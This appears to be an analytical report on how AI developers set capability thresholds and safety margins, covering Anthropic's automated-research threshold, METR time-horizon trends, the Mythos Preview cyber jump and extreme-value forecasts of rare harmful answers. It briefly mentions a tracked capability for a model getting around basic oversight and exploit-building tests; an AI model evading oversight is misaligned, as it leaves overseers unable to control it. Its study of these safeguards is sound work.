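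Anthropic reasoned in this way in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had relied on observation and rough predictions for some of its tests, rather than designing them to establish the safety margin the policy described. It judged that this posed minimal risk, partly because its models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly as the models grew, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. The judgement may well have been right at the time, but banks took reassurance from the same kind of evidence before 2007.

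Comparing a model with a recent trend can also mislead if the trend itself is unsafe. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on tests and risks that accompanied the model, described its ability to speed up the company's research as "in line with current trends". If each new model raised the pace of research by 20%, every one would be in line with the trend, but after four models the pace would have roughly doubled. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would show that increase.

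Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling in pace, so it uses the past both as a baseline and as a basis for forecasts. A calm record lowers both. The lower baseline makes the threshold trigger sooner, but the lower forecast makes it trigger later. If the forecast only extends the past trend, it can never show a doubling, however low the baseline is. Anthropic therefore needs another reason to expect acceleration, such as internal evidence that its models are already speeding up research.

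### How Anthropic met its threshold in November 2026

By mid-2026, whether the acceleration had reached a factor of two depended on very small differences. In its August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration below two. According to Zinner, METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. If the past pace used for comparison had been 1.5% slower, the factor would have been 2.

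In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

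METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A threshold of exactly two times falls in the middle of that range, so the estimate could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

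Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the study that Anthropic had already met its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study and was giving her own opinion. Her conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how steady progress was during METR's comparison period. Suppose progress ran at 8 points a year in the first half of that period and 12 in the second, averaging 10. A new pace of 20 points a year would be double the average but only 1.7 times the pace of the faster half. If that half covered three model generations without significant help from AI, Anthropic would not have met its threshold on observed progress alone.

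Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models.

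One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. In that model's system card, by contrast, the company did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers, the other way to meet the threshold. METR (2026) ran its own tests and found the model substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

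Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly to the system card's finding because METR had just estimated that AI research at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast. Zinner thinks both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. That seems logically right, because the pace of progress depends on several models and on the people and computers working with them, so it can double without any one model being responsible. But this also means that the system card is a poor place to look for a warning about acceleration.

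Anthropic had good reason to act on an expectation, because much of its evidence came from what it called "lagging indicators" in the filing. By the time a new model's test scores show faster progress, the research behind the model is already finished. Banks' counts of exceedances similarly came too late.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern when the danger is that AI progress may become too fast.

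The practical effect of the determination is also uncertain. Anthropic's policy for this threshold includes ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and detailed logs of all critical AI development that AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It does not include an automatic pause, but Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it is about to build a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

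Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Read literally, this definition may not yet cover any model at a company that has met the threshold through its expected rate of progress. Anthropic said in the November filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

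## Have AI capabilities jumped ahead of their trends?

AI capabilities have jumped ahead of their trend at least once. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Broader measures of ability have risen more steadily, although faster since 2024. These measures are so imprecise that they could miss a jump of several months.

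### Measuring a jump in months

To measure a jump, an analyst fits a trend to earlier models, works out what it predicts for the new model's release date, and divides the gap by the normal pace of progress:

months ahead = 12 × (actual score − predicted score) / points gained per year

Suppose scores have risen by 12 points a year and the trend predicts a score of 60. A new model that scores 67 is seven points, or seven months, ahead. If a measure grows by doubling, the analyst instead multiplies the doubling time by log₂(actual / predicted), so a model with twice the predicted value is one doubling time ahead.

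A jump differs from a lasting change in the trend's slope. If models jump seven months ahead of the trend and then improve at the old pace, they stay seven months ahead. If the pace doubles instead, they are six months ahead of the old trend after six months and a year ahead after a year. The first surprising model could be the result of either, so it usually takes several more releases to tell them apart.

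The size of a jump in months also depends on the period used to fit the trend. A seven-point gap equals seven months of progress at 12 points a year, but ten and a half months at 8 points a year. An analyst who fits the trend to a recent burst of progress will therefore tend to report smaller jumps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every three-digit addition problem wrong, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was much more accurate.

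Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They argued that the scoring rules had produced much of the sharpness. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole task right is

P = pⁿ

If a model must get 20 independent steps right to complete a task, raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 90% raises its success rate on the whole task from 1% to 12%, and raising the per-step rate to 99% brings it to 82%. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for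 a near miss.

This explains why scores leap, but the leaps still matter. Wei objected that for some tasks only an exact answer is useful. Partial success is also useless in many dangerous tasks, since a hacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps in an attack hasn't broken in. A capability threshold for completing an attack is in effect a pass-or-fail test, so the danger can rise abruptly while the underlying skill rises smoothly.

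A forecaster could try to predict the underlying skill and convert it into a success rate, but later research showed that this is hard even for multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, presented in 2025, Schaeffer and other colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the wrong answers. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises steadily to 30%. It will choose correctly if it gives each of three wrong answers about 23%, but not if it gives one of them 40%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how much probability the model will give each wrong answer.

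Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that small changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. The case for smooth progress is therefore stronger for averages over many tasks than for any single task.

### How long a task can models finish?

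METR has produced the best-known series. It introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model would complete half the time. METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task.

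From 2019 to early 2025, steady doubling fitted the results much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. The doubling has since sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave these doubling times, which imply the yearly growth in the last column:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days | 3.3× |
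| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5× |

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, although the new doubling time was within the old margin of error.

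Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore double its time horizon almost four times in that range with only a modest improvement in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

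Estimates for individual models have very wide error bars. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Taken at face value, that gain equals about six months of progress at the 2025 pace, or nine at the historical pace. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At the 2025 pace, horizons would take about 16 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top, so a jump equal to seven months of progress could easily go undetected.

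The slope of the time horizon trend is much more reliable than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes a human. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that makes every horizon 30% too low shifts the curve down without changing the doubling time. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data from METR.

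Improvements in models have also made the measurements less stable. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones. Since May, METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

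### Putting many tests on one scale

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and the expected score is

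score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the fit uses whichever tests a model has taken, analysts can compare an old model with a new one even if the two share few tests.

In late 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best scores on its index had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before that. The time-horizon series also shows faster progress, but more of its change came in 2025. The two series may differ partly because the index covers a wider range of abilities, and partly because some parts of the time-horizon scale are easier to advance through than others.

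Anthropic has built its own version of the index, which adds private benchmarks. Its error bars are about as large as the jumps under discussion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 157.3 to 165.4. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. Anthropic's best score therefore rose by about 16 points a year over the following two years, and the width of the interval around Mythos 5 equals roughly six months of progress at that rate.

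### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company described a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to turn known flaws into working attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined both. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test the second skill, into a specialised version of the index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

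The trend covers little more than a year of models, so Epoch AI had few data points for judging what a normal release looks like. Even so, the lower end of the interval is well above zero, and Anthropic's tests on real software support the same conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model had to turn known flaws in Firefox into attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

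Some people disputed the jump because GPT-5.5 seemed as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement to two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers used an early version that performed much like GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members received a stronger one. Many of the tests were also too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, so people were also searching much harder, which would uncover more flaws even if the tools were no better. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's work.

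Software that people have already searched thoroughly for flaws is the best test for separating ability from effort. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before Glasswing began. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is only one library, and a tool can't find many flaws where few remain, but the result suggests that earlier models were already good at this work. Epoch AI thinks the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws mattered. These could still save security teams a lot of time.

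### What bent Anthropic's trend?

Anthropic also looked at general ability. It split the history of its best models into two periods, fitted a line to each, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it made the split.

A single strong model can produce a range like this. Suppose four models, released six months apart, score 100, 104, 108 and 118. With the break at the third model, progress rises from 8 to 20 points a year, a ratio of 2.5. Moving the break to the second model lowers the later average to 14 points a year and the ratio to 1.75. Neither ratio shows whether the next model will return to the old pace.

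Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue, and that the size of the bend varied a lot when it changed its data or methods. It credited the bend to advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that AI had given them little help. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic also argued that its staff's productivity gains were too small to double the pace of progress. In a survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Because computing power also limits progress, Anthropic calculated that a doubling would take roughly ten times that improvement. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, but even if the true gain were twice the estimate, it would fall far short of that level.

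### Did later models repeat the jump?

The next Claude models showed no sign of a second jump. On Anthropic's index, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were back on the old trend. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were above it, with scores too close to tell apart. Anthropic didn't interpret Opus 5's score as a further change in slope, but it called the evidence inconclusive.

The results for cybersecurity are similar. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether models can carry out complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 in 36.7%, a modest improvement. Opus 4.8, which came out after Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 16.6%.

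Those releases fit a single step up at Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz, in his commentary on METR's November study, accepts that one could argue this from public models alone, but he argues that the case fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Including them raises the estimate of Anthropic's current pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate. On this evidence, the apparent jump in April was at least partly the start of a steeper trend.

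The cause of the acceleration may also have changed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration it saw in October. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This is consistent with Anthropic's account from April, because human researchers could have produced Mythos Preview and then used it to build its successors faster.

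### Is progress smooth enough to forecast?

People who think progress is smooth can point to simple trends that have held up well. Time horizons kept doubling at a fairly steady rate for six years while developers changed their methods and greatly increased the size of their models. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that there had been no very large jumps, despite several training runs much larger than GPT-4's and far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

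Mythos Preview may fit this pattern too. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz writes that the model is not a break in the trend after accounting for its greater size and the time since earlier models, but he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. A forecaster who knew the next model's size could have expected much of the gain, but outsiders rarely know this in advance.

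Different measures of ability also tend to rise together. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, using the relationship between general capability scores and time horizons in earlier models. Across 14 recent models, the capability scores accounted for almost 98% of the variation in horizons. But the prediction used capability scores measured on Mythos itself after the model existed, whereas a developer planning its safeguards has to forecast both the scores and the horizon.

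In January 2026, Cotra forecast the time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours. She allowed for faster progress and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 and a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

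An index that averages many abilities can hide a jump in one of them. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten abilities, each of which normally gains 10 points a year. If one gains an extra 30 points in a single release, it is three years ahead of its trend, but the index rises by only 3 extra points. That is less than four months of progress, well within the error bars of a real index. Yet the ability that jumped might be the one a capability threshold covers.

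Mythos Preview's results were uneven in this way. It was far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting Firefox, but its scores on two long virology tasks rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94. On a third virology test, which includes images, the score rose more, from 0.48 to 0.57. Some of the contrast arises because scores close to the maximum of 1 have little room to improve. Even so, a developer that tracked only virology would have had little warning of the jump in cybersecurity.

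The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023, found uneven progress even within cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* then reported continued improvement on single hacking challenges but a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while no other model had completed it. A modest gain in reliability at each step could produce that result, as Schaeffer and his co-authors would predict, but the model could still finish an attack that no earlier one had.

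This evidence has a weakness too, because an analyst with dozens of abilities to choose from will always find one that is unusually far ahead, and people naturally write about that one. Mythos Preview is less open to this objection because Anthropic named cybersecurity before Epoch AI checked it, but it is still only one clear case. The jump was also a matter of months, possibly as few as three. A jump of that size still matters if a developer's warning level sits only a few months of progress below its threshold.

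Past trends therefore seem good enough to forecast general ability to within perhaps half a year, if the forecaster allows for changes in slope. They are a poor guide to when a model will first complete a particular dangerous task. For some of those tasks, nobody has a usable trend. Epoch AI, for example, couldn't tell whether the ability to find flaws in source code had jumped, because it found no public benchmark of it that was still hard enough for the best models.

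## How large a safety margin would catch a jump in time?

A safety margin catches a jump in time only if it is at least as large as the jump plus the ordinary progress between two tests. If a jump equals seven months of usual progress and tests are three months apart, the margin must cover at least ten months of usual progress. Google DeepMind and Anthropic give no such figure in their policies, and the EU's code of practice leaves the size to each developer. The record of past releases is too short to show how large the next jump could be.

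### Alarms below the threshold

A developer that starts work on stronger safeguards only after a model has passed a capability threshold will probably be late. Better security can take months to build, and someone could steal the model in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that the most extreme harms could be immediate or irreversible, and may come with too little warning for developers to react. Developers therefore set an alarm level below the threshold, and the distance between the two is the safety margin.

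Google DeepMind has used this idea since its first framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "early warning evaluations" that the company would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. The company's researchers were also looking for ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. Without such a measure, a developer can't tell whether a failing model is one month or two years from succeeding.

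Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, the company checks whether the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusions. The company also sets "alert thresholds", meant to flag that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. It places them "marginally earlier" than the capability thresholds but doesn't say how much earlier.

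When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the capability threshold and prepares a response, which usually means stronger safeguards. If the model still seems far from the capability threshold and its risks are acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold instead. It may also test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the safety margin. That helps when progress speeds up gradually, but a sudden jump doesn't show up in the rate of progress until it has happened.

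In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels, which cover less extreme dangers than its main thresholds. The company wanted to spot these risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the main threshold covers severe harm. A model reaches the tracked level if it could help people with low to medium resources carry out attacks that cause "significant but not severe" harm.

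*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the policy research group GovAI, explains that tracked levels are thresholds in their own right, with their own safeguards. They are not alarms, though the tracked level for weapons could still give some early warning of the main threshold. Nobody can say how much, because, as the reviewer points out, Google DeepMind doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. A model might take a year to get from one level to the other or do it in a single release.

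The other tracked level concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. The main thresholds in the same category concern the acceleration and automation of AI research, so a model that reaches the tracked level could be either close to them or far from them. Google DeepMind has no tracked level for cybersecurity, the field in which Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead of its trend.

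### From fixed triggers to judgement

Anthropic's rules were more definite in September 2023, when the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing scaling or delaying new models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The rules also included comprehensive tests every three months and a 6× buffer.

Anthropic dropped its three-month testing schedule and its safety buffer in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in the changelog that the schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic also thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer.

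Anthropic's new rule called for comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which kept this rule, defines effective compute by performance, so an improvement equal to what four times the training compute would bring counts as a fourfold increase, even if it came from better algorithms. Anthropic had no comparable measure for improvements after training, so it used elapsed time.

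The company also informally forecast how test results would change before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This option was useful because it let the company take smaller steps as it got closer to danger.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules depend more on Anthropic's judgement than the old compute trigger did. For its AI research threshold, the company says it may be sensible to add earlier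 or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards, but it hasn't defined any.

### The margin in the EU's code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code of practice explicitly requires a safety margin. Signatories must include one when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and they must give details of it in their reports to the EU's AI Office. The margin has to allow for:

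- improvements in the model after the assessment
- tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do
- the past accuracy of similar assessments
- safeguards that people manage to disable or get around.

Signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. They carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market and, for their most capable models, normally update their report at least every six months. They must also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far.

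The list covers the main sources of error but doesn't say how large the margin should be. Considering past accuracy is a form of backtesting, and it has the same weakness as backtesting in banks. If progress has been steady, a developer's forecasts will have been accurate, and that record will seem to justify a small margin.

### The condition a margin has to meet

Suppose a developer measures capability in months of trend progress, so that a model on trend gains one month of capability per month. Let D be the number of months between tests, s the current pace as a multiple of the trend, and J the size of a jump. If a model is just below the alarm at one test, it can gain sD + J before the next. The alarm is therefore certain to come before the threshold only if the margin M satisfies

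M ≥ sD + J

Suppose the safety margin is six months, tests take place every three months, and a model progressing at the trend pace also makes a seven-month jump. The model gains 3 + 7 = 10 months before the next test and ends up four months past the threshold. If the underlying pace doubles, it gains 2 × 3 + 7 = 13 months and ends up seven months past the threshold.

| Months between tests (D) | Pace (s) | Jump (J) | Possible gain | Result with a six-month margin |
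|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 months below the threshold |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | At the threshold |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 4 months past it |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 7 months past it |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 months past it |

More frequent tests help if progress is fast but gradual, but they can't make up for a margin smaller than the jump. A seven-month jump will exceed a six-month margin even if the developer tests every day.

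A margin that fails the condition can still work, because the model may start well below the alarm. With a six-month margin, a model that starts five months below the alarm and gains ten sets off the alarm and stops one month short of the threshold. If the model is equally likely to start anywhere from zero to ten months below the alarm, a ten-month gain would carry it past both the alarm and the threshold between tests 40% of the time.

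A developer can also make J smaller by testing during training. A finished model seven months ahead of trend may have got there in several smaller steps, and testing partway through could reveal the first of them. This works less well if the gain comes from a new technique applied after training, or if the dangerous task is all-or-nothing.

### Time to respond

A developer whose margin is too small can still avoid a dangerous release if it tests every new model before release, because it will find out when one passes the threshold and can hold that model back. But it will then have to protect the model from theft and control its internal use with safeguards designed for a weaker one.

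To avoid this, the developer needs time to build stronger safeguards after the alarm. If that takes L months, and only one jump occurs in the whole period, the condition becomes

M ≥ s(D + L) + J

If preparation takes four months, the margin in the example has to be 14 months at the trend pace and 21 months at double that pace. If a test understates a model's ability by three months, the developer needs another three months of margin.

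Anthropic's original rules did fairly well on the simpler condition. If effective compute grows 9× a year, the company's example of a normal pace, a 6× buffer equals about 9.8 months of progress. Testing every three months can use up three of those months, which leaves 6.8 for a jump, almost enough for the one at Mythos Preview. Testing every six months would leave only 3.8.

Converting a margin from test scores to months also relies on the past pace of progress. If a developer had fixed its margin in points on Epoch AI's capability index before progress sped up in 2024, it would since have lost almost half its warning time.

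Developers can't solve the problem just by choosing a very large margin, because an alarm that comes two years early could make them delay useful models for no benefit. After several such alarms, their staff might stop taking the alarms seriously. The right margin depends partly on what the alarm triggers. A developer can set the alarm far below the threshold if it only leads to closer testing and planning, but false alarms do much more harm if they stop a release.

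### What ten or twenty releases can show

J is the hardest number to choose. Even for Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's estimate is so uncertain that the required margin could be anywhere from 6 to 16 months with tests every three months. The next jump could also be larger.

Suppose each release has a jump of some size, possibly zero or negative, and that all the jumps are drawn alike. This means that they come from the same process and that the order in which they occur carries no information. If there are no ties, each of n + 1 releases is equally likely to have the largest jump. The chance that the next one exceeds all n earlier ones is therefore

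1 / (n + 1)

If a developer sets J equal to the largest jump on record, the chance that the next release exceeds it is 9% after ten releases and 5% after 20. The developer should therefore expect this to happen fairly often, and the formula does not estimate how far the release would exceed J.

A developer might instead choose a size that counts as large, such as six months, and ask how often jumps of that size occur. If each release independently has a probability p of a large jump, the chance of seeing none in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

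p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Releases without a large jump | Highest rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 250 | 1.2% |

After ten releases without a large jump, the true rate could still be about one jump in every four releases. With four releases a year, that would mean a 70% chance of at least one large jump in the next year. These are upper limits, not best guesses, and the rate may be much lower. But a developer would need 299 releases without a large jump to show that the rate was below 1%, while a bank gets nearly that many daily results in a year.

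The upper limits on the rate of large jumps are higher once a developer has seen one. One jump in 10 releases is consistent with a rate of up to 39%, and one in 20 with a rate of up to 22%.

These figures are optimistic. They assume that releases are independent, but several may be versions of the same underlying model, so 20 releases might contain only six or seven real observations. Adding other companies' models gives a longer list, but companies copy one another's methods, so their jumps may happen at the same time. The calculation also requires people to decide beforehand what counts as a large jump, and they tend to decide after they have seen one.

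A change in training methods is a more serious problem, because it could cause a jump and also means that old and new releases no longer come from the same process. If a developer starts to rely much more on reinforcement learning, or lets AI systems do much of its research, 20 quiet releases under the old method may be almost no help in predicting the next one. Only releases under the new method count, so the record is least informative just after the change. After three quiet releases under the new method, the limit is still 63%.

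### Can extreme value theory fill the gap?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution follows one of a few standard shapes. An analyst can therefore fit that shape to the highest values seen so far and estimate how high rarer values will be.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict harmful responses that a developer's tests are too small to find. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before users send it billions. But a request that the model almost always refuses still has some small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this its elicitation probability, and they predicted how high it would be for the most dangerous request in a much larger set:

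−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is defined so that only one request in n has an elicitation probability of p(n) or higher. C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose that the most dangerous request in 100 succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. A tenfold increase in the number of requests has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If this pattern holds, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous in 100,000 once in ten. A developer could use this pattern to predict a serious problem even if no request succeeded during testing.

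The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 for each. When they used 900 requests to predict the most dangerous among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

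The gap between the two methods was much wider for forecasts of how many requests would pass a danger level that almost none had passed in testing. The extreme-value forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the normal-curve forecasts by 2,000 or more. Banks and investors had made a similar mistake when they estimated the risk of a crash from the size of ordinary price changes.

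Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled full answers and checked whether they contained a key ingredient or term. Their predictions of whether the most dangerous request would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

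However, they extrapolated only to larger numbers of requests, up to 1,000 times as many, with the same model and the same source of requests. They think the method would extend to billions of requests but couldn't check this. They also didn't test what happens when attackers change their approach in response to the model's refusals. Each fit used only ten data points, so a forecast can depend heavily on which requests happened to be in the test.

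The method can therefore help a developer estimate what its current model will do when many more people use it, which could reduce the part of the margin that allows for incomplete testing. It can't predict J, because a jump comes from a change in the model itself.

A developer could not simply apply the same mathematics to its past jumps either. Jones and colleagues took their ten highest values from at least 100 requests, so they were fitting the extreme end of the distribution. The ten highest from 20 releases would be half the developer's record and would include many ordinary releases. The developer would also have to assume that the next model comes from the same process as the earlier ones, and a new training method would make that assumption false.

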